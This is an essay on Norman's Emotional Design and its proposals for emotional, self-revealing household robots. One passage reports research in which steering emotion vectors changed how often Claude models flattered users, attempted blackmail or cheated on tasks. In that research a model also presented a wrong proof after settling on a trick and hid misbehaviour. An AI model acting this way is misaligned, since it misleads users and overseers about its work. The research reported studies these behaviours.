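# Don Norman's Emotional Design on emotional machines, robots and Asimov's laws

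## Norman, the book and its three levels of emotion

*Emotional Design* (2004), by the American cognitive scientist Donald A. Norman, is a book about how emotion affects the way people choose, use and judge everyday things. In its last two chapters, "Emotional Machines" and "The Future of Robots", Norman argues that robots working without human help will need their own kind of emotions and should show their real state to the people around them. He also finds Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics useful for working out how robots should behave.

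Norman studied electrical engineering at MIT and took a doctorate in mathematical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania in 1962. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he then spent most of his academic career at the University of California, San Diego, where he was the founding chair of the cognitive science department. He was a vice president at Apple from 1995 to 1997 and a professor at Northwestern University from 2001 to 2010. He also had experience with automation, having sat on a NASA advisory committee on machine intelligence and robotics in the late 1970s and consulted on nuclear control rooms in the early 1980s. He wrote his best-known book, *The Design of Everyday Things*, in the 1980s, convinced that most human error is really design error.

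That earlier book left emotion out, and designers complained that anyone who followed it would make things that were usable but ugly. Norman concedes the point in *Emotional Design*. He recalls borrowing a colour monitor in the early 1980s, concluding that colour added nothing to his work, and then refusing to give the monitor back. In the new book he tries to explain such behaviour. Part of his main evidence is an experiment by two Japanese researchers, Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura, who found that people perceived cash machines with attractive layouts as easier to use than ugly ones with identical functions. Noam Tractinsky, an Israeli scientist who doubted the result, repeated the study in Israel and found a stronger effect. Both studies concern how easy the machines seemed to use. For his further claim that attractive things actually work better, Norman relies on research by the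 psychologist Alice Isen, who found that people in a good mood solve problems more creatively.

Norman extends this idea to machines in the robot chapters. If emotion helps people act sensibly, he argues, a machine that must manage on its own will need something that does the same job. In *Why Machines Should Fear*, a profile for *Scientific American*, Gibbs (2004) presented this as a new cause for Norman, once known as a champion of usable design.

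### How robots entered the book

Two lines of work met in the book. The academic one began at Northwestern, where Norman joined the psychologists Andrew Ortony, who studies emotion, and William Revelle, who studies personality, in going back over the research on affect, behaviour and cognition. (Ortony had taken up emotion after hearing Norman, in a 1979 lecture, list it as the last of twelve issues for cognitive science. Norman admits that he had no idea at the time how to study it himself.)

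The other line was commercial. Bill Gross, of the company Idealab, had started Evolution Robotics to make robots for the home, and Norman joined its advisory board at his invitation in August 2001. A month later Norman gave the keynote address at a conference on human-robot interaction held by the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. His notes for the talk, *How Might Humans Interact with Robots?* (2001), already cover Asimov's laws, the value of emotion to a robot and the need for a robot to make its workings plain. A paper on the same theme followed in May 2002 for an IBM meeting on self-managing computers, and Norman, Ortony and Russell (2003) published it as *Affect and machine design*. Norman also visited the MIT laboratories of Rosalind Picard, who builds systems that detect human emotion, and Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot Kismet.

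Norman sat on the board of Evolution Robotics, so he had a commercial interest in home robots while he was writing about them. Chapter 6 includes a photograph of one of the company's prototypes, and Norman mentions his board seat some sixty pages later, in the acknowledgments. He kept the seat until 2013 and later advised other robotics firms, including Intuition Robotics, which makes the ElliQ robot for older people. By his own account, he concluded that robots need emotions after he had joined the board. These ties are a reason to be cautious about his confidence that home robots were coming, but less of a reason to doubt the psychological model, which grew out of his work with Ortony and Revelle.

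### Affect, emotion and cognition

Norman distinguishes between affect, cognition and emotion. *Affect* is the system that quickly judges whether what a person encounters is good or bad, safe or dangerous, with or without the person's awareness. *Cognition* interprets the world. *Emotion* is conscious affect with an identified cause and object. For example, a queasy unease that you cannot explain is affect, while anger at Harry, the used-car salesman who overcharged you, is emotion.

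Besides forming judgments, affect tenses or relaxes the muscles and changes how the brain works. It changes the brain through neurotransmitters, chemicals that alter how nerve cells pass on their signals. Negative affect narrows attention to the details of one problem, which helps in escaping from danger. Positive affect broadens attention and makes a person more curious and easier to interrupt. This ability to change how everything else works is the part of emotion that matters most for Norman's machines.

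Norman illustrates the independence of affect with a plank ten metres long and one metre wide. Anyone can dance on it when it lies on the ground. At a height of three metres people walk along it carefully, and at a hundred metres most will not go near it, although the walking is no harder. They may explain that the plank could break or the wind could blow them off, but Norman holds that they come up with these reasons after fear has already stopped them. The example is weaker than it looks because a fall from a hundred metres is fatal, so someone reasoning calmly would also stay off. It does show that the fear comes before any reasoning and does not depend on it.

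### The three levels

Norman, Ortony and Revelle explain the plank, and much else, by dividing the brain's work into three levels. The book calls these visceral, behavioral and reflective, while Norman and colleagues call them Reaction, Routine and Reflection. Norman introduces the differences with a wire fence between an animal and its food. A chicken is likely to strain at the fence forever, while a dog runs around it. A person also walks around it, but then thinks about the problem and moves the fence.

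The *visceral* level works by pattern matching. It compares sensory input with patterns that evolution has fixed and marks a match as good or bad. Norman's best guess at the built-in triggers includes warm places, sweet tastes and smiling faces as good, and heights, sudden loud sounds and looming objects as bad. The level is fast because it does so little. It readies the muscles and alerts the levels above, but it cannot reason or compare the present case with past ones. Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2003), in *Affect and Proto-affect in Effective Functioning*, the fullest statement of the theory, add that a simple pattern matcher trades accuracy for speed, so it raises false alarms and misses real dangers.

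Norman wants household robots to fear heights, so a robot at the top of a staircase is a useful example. At the visceral level, when a sensor at the robot's front edge no longer detects floor, a simple circuit stops the wheels and alerts the higher levels. The circuit has no representation of stairs, falling or the cost of a new robot, so it might also stop the wheels at a harmless step of a few centimetres.

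The *behavioral* level, like the visceral level, receives information from the senses and controls movement, but it runs learned routines. These need no conscious attention, so a driver can steer through traffic while thinking about something else, and a good pianist can hold a conversation while playing. Ortony and colleagues also give this level expectations, which matter for robots. Experience builds up an unspoken model of what normally happens next, and the behavioral level can detect a departure from it and correct a small one, but cannot work out what the departure means. Suppose the robot was following its usual route from the kitchen to the living room and reached the stairs where its routine required more floor. The alert from the visceral level interrupts the routine, and the robot backs away and tries a detour it has used before. If the detour also ends at the stairs, the behavioral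 level has no other response available.

The *reflective* level works on what goes on in the other two levels and has no direct connection to the senses or the muscles. It is the slowest of the three, and it specializes in thinking about thought, which includes remembering, planning, imagining what might have happened, and forming general ideas. A robot with such a level could work out that it keeps arriving at the staircase because somebody has moved a bookcase, correct its map, and avoid that corridor the next day. It could also decide to ask its owner for help.

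Signals travel both up and down the levels. Norman calls processing "bottom-up" when perception starts it, as when the missing floor interrupts the robot's route, and "top-down" when thought starts it, as when a person grows anxious by imagining a fall. The upper levels can also strengthen or inhibit the ones below. The reflective level does this only by biasing them. In a model Norman published with the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in 1986, "will" is a control signal that adds activation to a desired activity, making it more likely to happen. (Norman was later pleased to learn that roboticists were using the paper.) If the robot at the staircase had legs and could climb, its reflective level could weaken the halt signal so that a stair-climbing routine could run.

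Such inhibition often fails in people. Ortony and colleagues give three reasons: the routine may begin before reflection has finished, the inhibiting signal may be too weak, or the emotional state itself may make reflection hasty and shallow. They describe how one of them disturbed a huge crocodile while driving slowly over a dry river bed in Africa with the windows open. He stopped the car, leaned across to roll up the far window, then rolled up his own and drove on. He realised how terrified he was only after he had reached safety. Driving on at once would have been better, but his behavioral level ran its routines for stopping and for closing windows.

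The table sets out how Ortony and colleagues distinguish the levels, under the names that the book uses.

| | Visceral | Behavioral | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input from the senses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct control of movement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning | Getting used to a stimulus; simple association | Learning from results; reasoning from past cases | New concepts, analogies, "what if" reasoning |
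| Grasp of time | Present, with a crude record of the past | Past and present, with a crude idea of the future | Past, present, future and the merely possible |
| Form of affect | A bare positive or negative value | "Primitive" emotions, such as a bad feeling about something that may happen | Full emotions, with a cause and a name |

The book is less precise about time than the theory behind it. Norman writes that the visceral and behavioral levels are both about "now", while Ortony and colleagues give the behavioral level a rudimentary sense of the future, without which it could not expect anything. The stricter version is the useful one for a robot builder, because a robot whose behavioral level had no sense of the future could react to an edge but could not be wary of one it was approaching.

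Ortony and colleagues match the three levels only roughly to parts of the brain. They note a resemblance to the "triune brain", an older theory of three brain layers that they call problematic in many ways, and they say that some of their decisions about which function belongs at which level are speculative. Norman's popular account is much more confident, and a reviewer for Leonardo Digital Reviews objected that he glossed over controversies about the social and cultural side of affect. These doubts matter less for the robot chapters than for the claims about people, because an engineer can build fast safety circuits, a layer of skills above them and a supervisor on top whether or not the brain is organised that way. In 2003, Ortony and colleagues placed the robot vacuum cleaner entirely at the lowest level and expert systems, programs that perform well in one specialised field, at the middle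 one. They doubted that any machine of the day operated at the reflective level.

### Conceptual model and system image

Two further terms come from Norman's earlier work on design. A *conceptual model* is a person's understanding of what a device is and how it works. The designer has one but never meets the user, who has to build their own from the device's shape, responses and feedback, and perhaps from the advertising and the manual (which most people do not read). Norman calls all of this the *system image*. His favourite example is a set of seat controls in a Mercedes-Benz, which are shaped like a small car seat, so that lifting the part that looks like the cushion raises the real cushion.

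A robot makes the problem harder because it moves and acts without a new command each time. Norman therefore counts its facial expressions and body language as part of its system image. In the 2001 keynote he added personality, arguing that a consistent character helps people know what to expect. His example was Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which behaves like a puppy. Owners expect a puppy to misunderstand orders and botch tricks, so these failures fit Aibo's character and even add to its charm.

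### The household Norman imagined

The robots in chapter 6 work in a home that people have rebuilt around them. A general-purpose servant robot fetches drinks, picks up dirty dishes, runs simple errands and supervises the other robots. The others are specialists, and most stay in one place. In the kitchen, a refrigerator, pantry, cooker, coffeemaker and dishwasher pass food and crockery to one another and communicate wirelessly. Norman expects the servant to look something like R2D2 from *Star Wars*, with a cylindrical or rectangular body on wheels, tracks or legs, an arm or tray, and sensors all around. He sees little reason beyond entertainment to build one that looks like a person.

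Norman uses the task of fetching a can of soda to explain why he wants specialized robots. He considers understanding the order and finding the way to the refrigerator relatively simple. Pulling the door open takes strength, dexterity and wheels that do not slip. Finding a can behind other food takes good vision, and the robot arms of 2004 could not get it out without wrecking everything in front of it. Norman proposes changing the refrigerator. A drink-dispensing robot holds six or twelve cold cans behind an automatic door. The servant robot signals its request by infrared or radio and sets its tray in front of the dispenser, which opens the door and pushes out a can. People can also get a drink by pressing a button.

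Norman expects houses to be adapted for robots too. Owners would remove raised door thresholds, mark staircases with lights, infrared transmitters or reflective tape, and put up barcodes that robots could use to locate themselves. They would also add charging points and perhaps closets for the robots. Norman compares these changes to the garages, driveways and worldwide network of roads that people built for cars. He expects the process to take decades and predicts that robots will flourish during the first half of the twenty-first century.

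The machines on sale when the book came out were far more modest. The Roomba, made by iRobot, was a squat vacuum cleaner on wheels that could get under furniture. Sensors made robots like it stop or back away when they bumped into something or came too close to a stair. Aibo could play, show boredom and return to its charger when its battery ran low, even if its owner wanted to keep playing. Some owners firmly believed that their Aibo recognised them, but it could not.

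Soon after the book, Norman warned readers not to believe the hype about home robots in *Robots in the Home*, a column for the magazine *Interactions* that disclosed his seat on the Evolution Robotics board. He wrote that home robots were good for entertainment, vacuuming and mowing lawns. He thought linked kitchen appliances were a likely next step, and that sorting laundry was hard but possible. He rated picking up dirty items around the house, the servant robot's basic chore, "doubtful".

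## Deciding which emotions a robot needs

Norman's case for machine emotion starts with a servant robot that has many jobs and nobody to tell it which comes first. A machine without a caretaker must keep choosing what to do next, often with too little information. In Norman's examples, a robot cannot tell whether a walkway will hold its weight, or whether something dangerous is behind a post. If it tried to reason through everything that might go wrong, it could stand still all day. Norman argues that people facing the same kind of choice rely on affect, which leaves them fewer options to think about. He concludes that machines working in the same conditions need an equivalent suited to machine problems, such as keeping dirt out of their moving parts.

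Most of this is easy to accept, but the last step is weaker, because something other than affect might serve the same purpose in a machine. Norman mentions people choosing between Monday and Tuesday for an appointment, or between rice and a baked potato, where they can't decide by reason alone. A robot could pick at random. The argument therefore depends on harder cases, in which a random choice or a fixed rule would go wrong.

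### The job of each state

Norman says the emotions a robot needs depend on its tasks, its surroundings and who it interacts with. The states he proposes for a household robot include the following.

| State | What sets it off | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Heights, hot objects | Keeps away |
| Fatigue | Falling energy, wear | Recharges before it runs down |
| Pain | A strained motor or joint | Limits its movements to prevent more damage |
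| Surprise | Something unexpected, such as a collision or sudden darkness | Stops and works out why |
| Anxiety | The failure of a component | Slows down, postpones less important jobs, looks for the cause |
| Frustration | Lack of progress | Gives up for now and does something else |
| Pride | A job done well | Repeats what worked and tries to improve |

Fatigue and pain are the simplest to build because they only require the robot to read its own sensors, though Norman admits that fatigue is not strictly an affective state. Surprise requires the robot to compare what happens with what it predicted. Crude versions of fear are already common. A fuse cuts the current when a machine draws too much, and some computers switch to a battery when the power fails, save their data and alert an operator. Norman wants such circuits to also trigger a search for the cause, as the visceral level does in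 people.

Pride is the emotion with the least obvious use in a robot. Norman asks how his toaster will ever get better at making toast the way he likes it unless it has some pride. He means that a machine won't learn from its results unless it has a reason to prefer good ones to bad ones. A learning algorithm gets this from a reward signal, a number it is designed to increase, and Norman's description of pride doesn't clearly require anything more.

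*Alertness*, a state Norman proposed in his 2001 keynote *How Might Humans Interact with Robots?*, better shows what affect could add. He imagines a search-and-rescue robot with a limited battery. It normally moves slowly to save power so that it can cover as much ground as possible. When its sensors pick up a promising lead, it speeds up, changes how it scans and perhaps turns on brighter lights, which uses more energy but improves its chance of finding someone. One signal changes how several parts of the robot work at once, as affect does in Norman's theory of the mind.

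### The coffee deadlock

Norman's most detailed example is about frustration. He asks the servant robot for a cup of coffee. The coffeemaker has no clean cups, so it asks the pantry for some. The pantry has none and asks the dishwasher, which has no dirty cups to wash and asks the servant to go and find some. The servant declines because it is busy waiting for coffee. The machines are now in a *deadlock*, each waiting for the next in a loop.

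Norman's solution is for the servant to get frustrated and give up on the coffee for a while. He gives no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose that the servant's frustration starts at 0, rises by one point for each minute without progress, and makes it give up at 5. After five minutes without progress, the servant puts the coffee order on hold, accepts the dishwasher's request and spends ten minutes collecting cups. The wash takes half an hour, and the pantry and coffeemaker need another five minutes. The coffee arrives 50 minutes after the order, whereas a servant without frustration would never deliver it.

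Now suppose the threshold is 2 and a pot of coffee normally takes four minutes. The servant walks away halfway through, although nothing is wrong. It starts to clear the table, waits two minutes for someone to finish eating, and leaves that job too, so it is always busy but never finishes anything. A very high threshold would prevent this, but the owner would wait far too long whenever there was a real deadlock. No single threshold suits both a four-minute brew and a half-hour wash, so the robot also needs to know roughly how long each job should take.

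Norman adds that the servant should learn from the episode and start collecting dirty dishes regularly. He introduces pride here, which would make the robot want to avoid getting stuck the same way twice.

Frustration, as Norman describes it, is hard to tell apart from a timeout, a programming device that abandons a request after a fixed wait. Engineers used timeouts to break deadlocks long before Norman wrote, and calling the timer "frustration" does not make it work better.

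Norman's keynote suggests that frustration differs from a timer, because it describes frustration and anxiety as judgments about the likelihood of success. A timer measures only how long the robot has waited. If the coffeemaker reported that the pot was nearly full, the timer would keep running, but a robot that estimated its chances would become less frustrated. Frustration could also build up across jobs. A robot that had failed at the coffee, the laundry and a jammed door in one morning might reasonably infer that it was faulty and ask for help, which three separate timers would not lead it to do. Both features go beyond a timeout, but a timeout is enough for the coffee example.

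### The anxious disk array

The 2003 paper by Norman and colleagues gives a stronger example, a disk array, which is a group of disks that stores data with enough duplication to survive the loss of one disk. When a disk fails, the array keeps working, so the programs that use it may carry on as normal, but a second failure could destroy the data. The paper proposes that the system should become "anxious". In the book, Norman writes that after any component failure, an anxious machine would act more conservatively, perhaps by slowing down or postponing jobs that can wait, while it tried to deal with the cause.

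An engineer who has foreseen the failure can do better than this by having the array switch to a spare disk and send a message to the operator. Norman and colleagues defend anxiety as a *weak method*, the term in artificial intelligence for a general way of solving problems that uses no special knowledge of the problem. Weak methods are usually slower and less efficient than specific ones, but they can still help when nobody has written a specific fix. Norman similarly argues that designers could give the robots enough intelligence to solve each deadlock, but new problems come up faster than designers can anticipate them.

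The general warning signal is the best part of the case for machine emotion. An unfamiliar fault should plausibly make a machine more careful, and a general signal can reach programs written without disk faults in mind. But a general response can also make things worse. If the second disk is about to fail, the data need copying quickly, and a machine that slows down in response to every threat may lose them. Norman and colleagues have a good argument for including a general response alongside the specific ones, but the book's examples are thought experiments, and testing would have to show whether it helps more often than it harms.

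### The evidence from brain damage

Norman's evidence that people need affect to make decisions comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose book *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes patients with damage to the front of the brain. The best-known is "Elliot", called EVR in the scientific papers, who was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (Colombetti, 2008) reports that he still scored average or better on tests of intelligence and memory. But he took about two hours to get ready for work, could spend hours deciding where to eat, and refused to throw away dead houseplants. He also put all his money into a partnership with a man of doubtful reputation, against his family's advice, and went bankrupt.

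Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. Experience attaches bodily feelings to kinds of events, and these feelings return when a person considers a similar option, marking it as good or bad. Patients like Elliot lack these markers and have to rely on reasoning alone.

Damasio's group tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks. Each card in decks A and B pays $100, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. Each card in decks C and D pays only $50, but every ten cards bring just $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players tried all the decks, leaned towards A and B at first, and came to prefer C and D after about 20 to 40 cards. Patients with damage like Elliot's never switched. In a later study, healthy players also began to sweat slightly before choosing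 a card, and more so before choosing from a bad deck, but the patients did not.

Critics doubt Damasio's interpretation of the task. In a 2004 study discussed in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players detailed questions about each deck. They argued that players can consciously learn which decks are good early in the game, and so need no hidden emotional signal. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) reports that in 13 of 17 studies, participants chose deck B, which has rare but large losses, as often as the profitable deck D. Defenders reply, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, that none of the criticisms refutes the hypothesis and that other kinds of evidence support it.

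Colombetti's criticism matters most for Norman. She points out that Damasio's group describe Elliot both as unable to decide and as deciding rashly, which are different problems with different explanations. In one version of the hypothesis, people need bodily feelings to choose at all, while in the other, the feelings make them consider long-term results. Norman needs the first version, since his robot is in danger of standing still, but Damasio's group used the gambling task to support the second. The patients in the task had no trouble choosing cards but chose badly. Colombetti adds that the task is a poor test even of foresight, because a player who cared only about the likely value of the next card would also learn to avoid the bad decks.

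### Sloman's objection

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, argues that Damasio's evidence does not show that intelligence requires emotion. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and intelligent behaviour, but emotion and good judgment might depend on some common mechanism in the brain without either depending on the other. Sloman (2009), in *Damasio's Error*, gives the example of a damaged car battery, which silences the horn and stops the car from starting, even though a car does not need a working horn to start.

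The objection is even stronger for machines, because an engineer can choose what to connect, whereas evolution may have given people a brain in which the two are hard to separate. Sloman also denies that people always need emotion to choose between conflicting aims. He says they can choose calmly, using preferences or principles they have learned.

Sloman sees merit in some of what Norman wants to build. In 1981 he and Monica Croucher argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that can interrupt one process when another detects something urgent. Such mechanisms make emotional states possible. But in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) complains that many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions. In his view, the robot needs these mechanisms, and emotional disturbance is a possible side effect of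 them.

Sloman then argues that the claim that intelligent action requires emotion is either trivial or false, depending on the definition. It is trivially true if "emotion" covers every goal and preference. If the word means one process disrupting another, as when people become "emotional", the claim is false, because such disruption often gets in the way of sensible action. Norman's machine emotion falls between these two definitions. It is narrower than preference because it changes how the whole machine works, and broader than disruption because it is supposed to help. His proposal is therefore more than a truism, but he cannot rely on Damasio for support and has to show that a shared signal of this kind works better than the alternatives.

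### Functional or felt

Norman opens his chapter with a scene from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL tells the astronaut Dave that it is afraid as he shuts it down. Norman suspects that the fear is not real, because a frightened person would slam doors or threaten Dave, but HAL only says that it is afraid. He writes that HAL's knowledge of fear is not connected to feelings or to action.

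That sentence requires real fear both to affect action and to be felt. A robot that backs away from a staircase can meet the first requirement but may not meet the second, and Norman offers no way to find out. Almost everything else in the chapter requires only that emotions affect action. The anxious machine postpones jobs and the frustrated servant leaves the kitchen, and both would work equally well if they felt nothing. Norman sometimes goes further, as when he says that positive emotions would make robots "feel good about themselves", but his argument does not depend on this. HAL is also an awkward example of fear without action, since by this point in the film it has killed the rest of the crew.

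The distinction helps answer an early critic. In *Machines have feelings too*, a column published in *The Independent* shortly before the book, Arthur (2003) objected that emotions are all or nothing. He argued that a computer could not have pride without first having happiness and desire, and that the first emotional machines would be like babies, prone to tantrums and unexplained refusals. He also disliked the idea of a computer that weighed every keystroke against its own willingness to be interrupted, and thought machines should remain disinterested.

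Arthur's claim that emotions are all or nothing fails if a robot's emotions are functional states, because an engineer can add a frustration signal without adding happiness or any other emotion. Arthur's worry about tantrums is stronger, since a robot servant with its frustration threshold set too low would behave much as he feared. His point about interruption is also stronger. In Norman's theory, negative affect narrows attention, so an anxious robot might be slower to respond to a new order, including an order to stop.

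### Machines without designed emotions

Norman predicted that machines would not be "smart and sensible" until they had emotions as well as intelligence. By 2026, language models were writing software and carrying out long tasks as agents, though their developers had not designed an emotion system for them. Household robots avoid stairs and return to their chargers using ordinary sensors and schedulers. If Norman meant that engineers would have to build in emotions deliberately, he was wrong about "smart", though "sensible" is harder to judge. He could reply that a stair sensor is already a simple form of affect, since he says much the same about fuses, but if fuses count, almost no machine could be a counterexample to his prediction.

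In *Imagination Power*, an undated Imminent interview that appeared after his 2023 book *Design for a Better World*, Norman says that AIs "do not have emotions (although they can frame them)". He still holds that people need both emotion and cognition. Yet he expects AI systems to become capable of everything people do, first as thinking machines and then in robot bodies, and he thinks their differences from people will make them good collaborators. These statements are hard to reconcile with his earlier view that successful robots would have to have emotions, which he does not mention.

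Research on language models complicates the decision about which emotions a robot needs, because models may acquire something like emotions without anyone designing them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity, and averaged the recordings for each emotion to get a pattern they call an emotion vector. They then strengthened particular vectors while the model worked, a technique called steering.

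In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Steering also changed how often the model flattered users, attempted blackmail, or cheated on tasks by exploiting loopholes. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar effects in models with as few as 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

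Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything. Like Norman's affect, the states change what the system prefers and does, but they differ in how long they last. The servant's frustration builds over minutes, while the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The model can still keep track of a character's emotions by looking back over earlier text.

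In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, the Cambridge astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris (2026) discusses two results from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that bear on Norman's proposals. In tests of destructive behaviour, steering with positive emotions made the model more likely to take harmful actions, while steering with negative ones made it stop and think, which is roughly what Norman wanted anxiety to do. But when the model was failing at a task, its "desperate" vector rose and then dropped once it found a way forward, even if that way was cheating. In one case, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trick, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof.

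Frustration only makes a machine try something else, which may be worse. The coffee example hides this problem because the servant's frustration leads it to collect cups, which happens to be what the household needs. Pride has a similar weakness if it rewards a robot for appearing to have finished.

Peiris doubts that emotions explain these results at all. She suggests that the model represents its situation, such as having few options left, and that the vectors pick this up because people describe such situations in emotional language. She notes that steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation increased cheating without making its writing sound desperate. She proposes checking the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its misbehaviour. If they stay flat while other signs of concealment are strong, an explanation based on emotion is missing something important. On her account,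 a model's grasp of its situation plays the role Norman gave to affect, and a designer who adjusted only the emotions might change the machine's tone more than its behaviour.

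## Making a robot show its state and earn trust

A robot that slows down because it is anxious, or leaves the kitchen because it is frustrated, looks broken to an owner who does not know why. Norman therefore wants robots to show their state as well as act on it. His argument builds on chapter 5 of *Emotional Design*, where he explains why people trust some products and get angry at others.

For Norman, trusting a thing means counting on it to perform exactly as expected. This requires both reliable performance and accurate expectations. People form their expectations from advertising, from experience with the product and, perhaps most of all, from their conceptual model of it. Feedback shows them what stage the work has reached and whether it is going smoothly. People easily trust a kitchen knife because little can go wrong with it except breaking. Norman considers computers the worst in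 this respect, because people cannot see what they are doing and so do not know what to expect.

Norman's best example is a car that runs out of fuel. If the gauge was close to empty and the warning light had flashed, the driver blames himself for putting off refuelling. He may even trust the car more, since it correctly indicated that the fuel would run out. If the light never came on, he blames the car. If the needle kept wavering, he doesn't know how to interpret it and stops trusting it.

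In the first case the car fails to get the driver home but still gains his trust, because its display was accurate. Similarly, a servant robot that warns its owner it may not fit through a door, and then gets stuck, should lose less trust than one that gets stuck without warning.

Robots will fail often enough for this to matter. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba, estimates in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration to work 99.9% of the time. At that reliability, a servant robot doing 20 errands a day would still fail about once every 50 days.

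### Honest and fake displays

Norman wants a robot to show whether it has understood a request, whether it finds the task easy or difficult, and whether it judges the task inappropriate. It should look confident or anxious, energetic or exhausted, and frustrated when it is stuck. Its owner can then rephrase an instruction or offer help, and gradually learns which jobs suit the robot.

Norman objects to the way many researchers produce such displays, in which the robot decides that it is happy or sad and then puts on the matching face. "It is fake, and, moreover, it looks fake," he writes. In people, affect normally moves the face directly, and since most affective states are mixtures, the resulting expressions are mixed too. Norman wants the motors in a robot's face to respond to its internal states in the same way. He compares the put-on face to the smile of someone whose job requires smiling,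 and to the cute on-screen helpers that people kept asking him how to turn off.

Suppose a robot is low on power and unsure which of two cups its owner wants. If its designers have made it smile whenever it speaks, the owner sees a cheerful robot and sends it upstairs. If its posture depends on its battery level and its face on its confidence, the owner sees it droop and hesitate, and can point to the right cup or send it to recharge. Linking the display to the robot's internal state prevents the designers from deceiving the owner, but a robot that is confident and mistaken will still look confident.

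Whether the display has to be emotional is also less clear. The fuel gauge shows a machine's state as truthfully as any example in the book, without having a face. An anxious expression can attract attention from across a room, but it cannot show whether the problem is the battery or the stairs. Norman's 2001 keynote, *How Might Humans Interact with Robots?*, proposes that robots use words for that. A robot should repeat back its understanding of the task, describe how it will do it and mention any obstacles, such as not knowing the route. Norman rejects error messages altogether. When a robot cannot follow a command, it should explain which part it has understood and ask for help with the rest.

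Norman also proposed in the keynote that a robot should not talk better than it understands. A foreigner who spoke fluent English but understood only pidgin would mislead everyone, because his fluency would hide the need to simplify. Norman thought in 2001 that real language understanding was decades away, so he wanted robots to speak as imperfectly as they understood. Language models have since made much of this unnecessary, because they can follow ordinary requests. A related mismatch remains, since a model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

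### A shape that fits the task

A robot's body also creates expectations. Norman argues that form should follow function, so a robot coffeemaker should look like a coffeemaker, and a robot needs legs only if it has to cross rough ground or climb stairs. Brooks applies the same idea to trust, arguing that a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is. The Roomba is a flat disk with a handle, so people can correctly guess that it can't climb a step and that they can pick it up. A human shape leads customers to expect far more, and Brooks warns that they will be disappointed when the robot cannot deliver it.

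Norman also credits the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori with a further reason to avoid human shapes, now known as the *uncanny valley*. People like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human but moves wrongly repels them, as a zombie does. Norman adds that even a perfect replica might disturb people because they could not tell it from a person. He thinks C3PO of *Star Wars* avoids the problem because it is so clumsy.

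In his endnotes, Norman admits that he took the argument from an essay by Dave Bryant, who attributed it to Mori. Norman bought Mori's book, *The Buddha in the Robot*, and found "not even a hint" of the argument there. Mori had published it in a short Japanese essay in 1970. Norman kept the argument because he thought it was a great point, but he supports it with only a few films and novels.

The warning is in tension with his wish for robot faces that have something like human muscles, because the more closely a face copies the human one, the nearer it comes to Mori's valley. R2D2 suggests that a robot could avoid this problem by having no face, since audiences still read its moods from its shaking head, rocking body and unintelligible sounds.

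### Automation that hides its limits

The keynote's most serious example of a machine that fails to show its state is the autopilot. In some accidents, Norman says, an aircraft became unbalanced and the automation quietly compensated. The imbalance grew until the automation reached the limit of its control and stopped compensating. The pilots, unaware that anything was wrong, suddenly had to fly an unstable aircraft.

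Norman imagines what a more communicative system would have said aloud. It would first have said that the aircraft was unbalanced and that it was compensating. Later it would have reported that the problem was getting worse and suggested looking for the cause. Finally, it would have warned that it would reach its limit in one minute if the change continued at the same rate. A human pilot would have told a colleague much the same. This example is stronger than the smiling robot because the warnings give the crew time to act, and the last one estimates how much time they have.

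A better display helps only if somebody is paying attention to it. Norman argues that the worst design automates whatever engineers can automate and leaves a person to monitor the rest. A pilot flying from California to Japan may have nothing to do for ten hours and then need to take over at once, without a clear picture of what has happened. Automation also tends to fail when the weather, the engines and the radios are all causing trouble, which is when the pilot most needs help. Norman advises automating a task completely, as carmakers did with the choke, or having people and machines share the work throughout, each doing what they do best.

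This advice is hard to follow during development, because a machine that will one day do the whole job usually spends years doing most of it. Full automation can also leave people nearby with no way to communicate with the machine. Brooks describes driverless cars in San Francisco and Austin that drove into fire scenes, could not process the situation and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. The firefighters could neither move the cars nor communicate with them, whereas they could have shouted at a human driver. A robot that shares space with people has to receive messages from them as well as show its state.

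### Reading people's emotions

Norman wants some of these messages to be emotional. A servant robot that notices someone struggling might offer help, and one that hears an argument might go to another room. Cameras can pick up facial expressions, including fleeting ones that people fail to suppress, and microphones can pick up the pitch, loudness and tempo of a voice. Other sensors can measure heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and the slight sweating that changes the skin's electrical conductivity.

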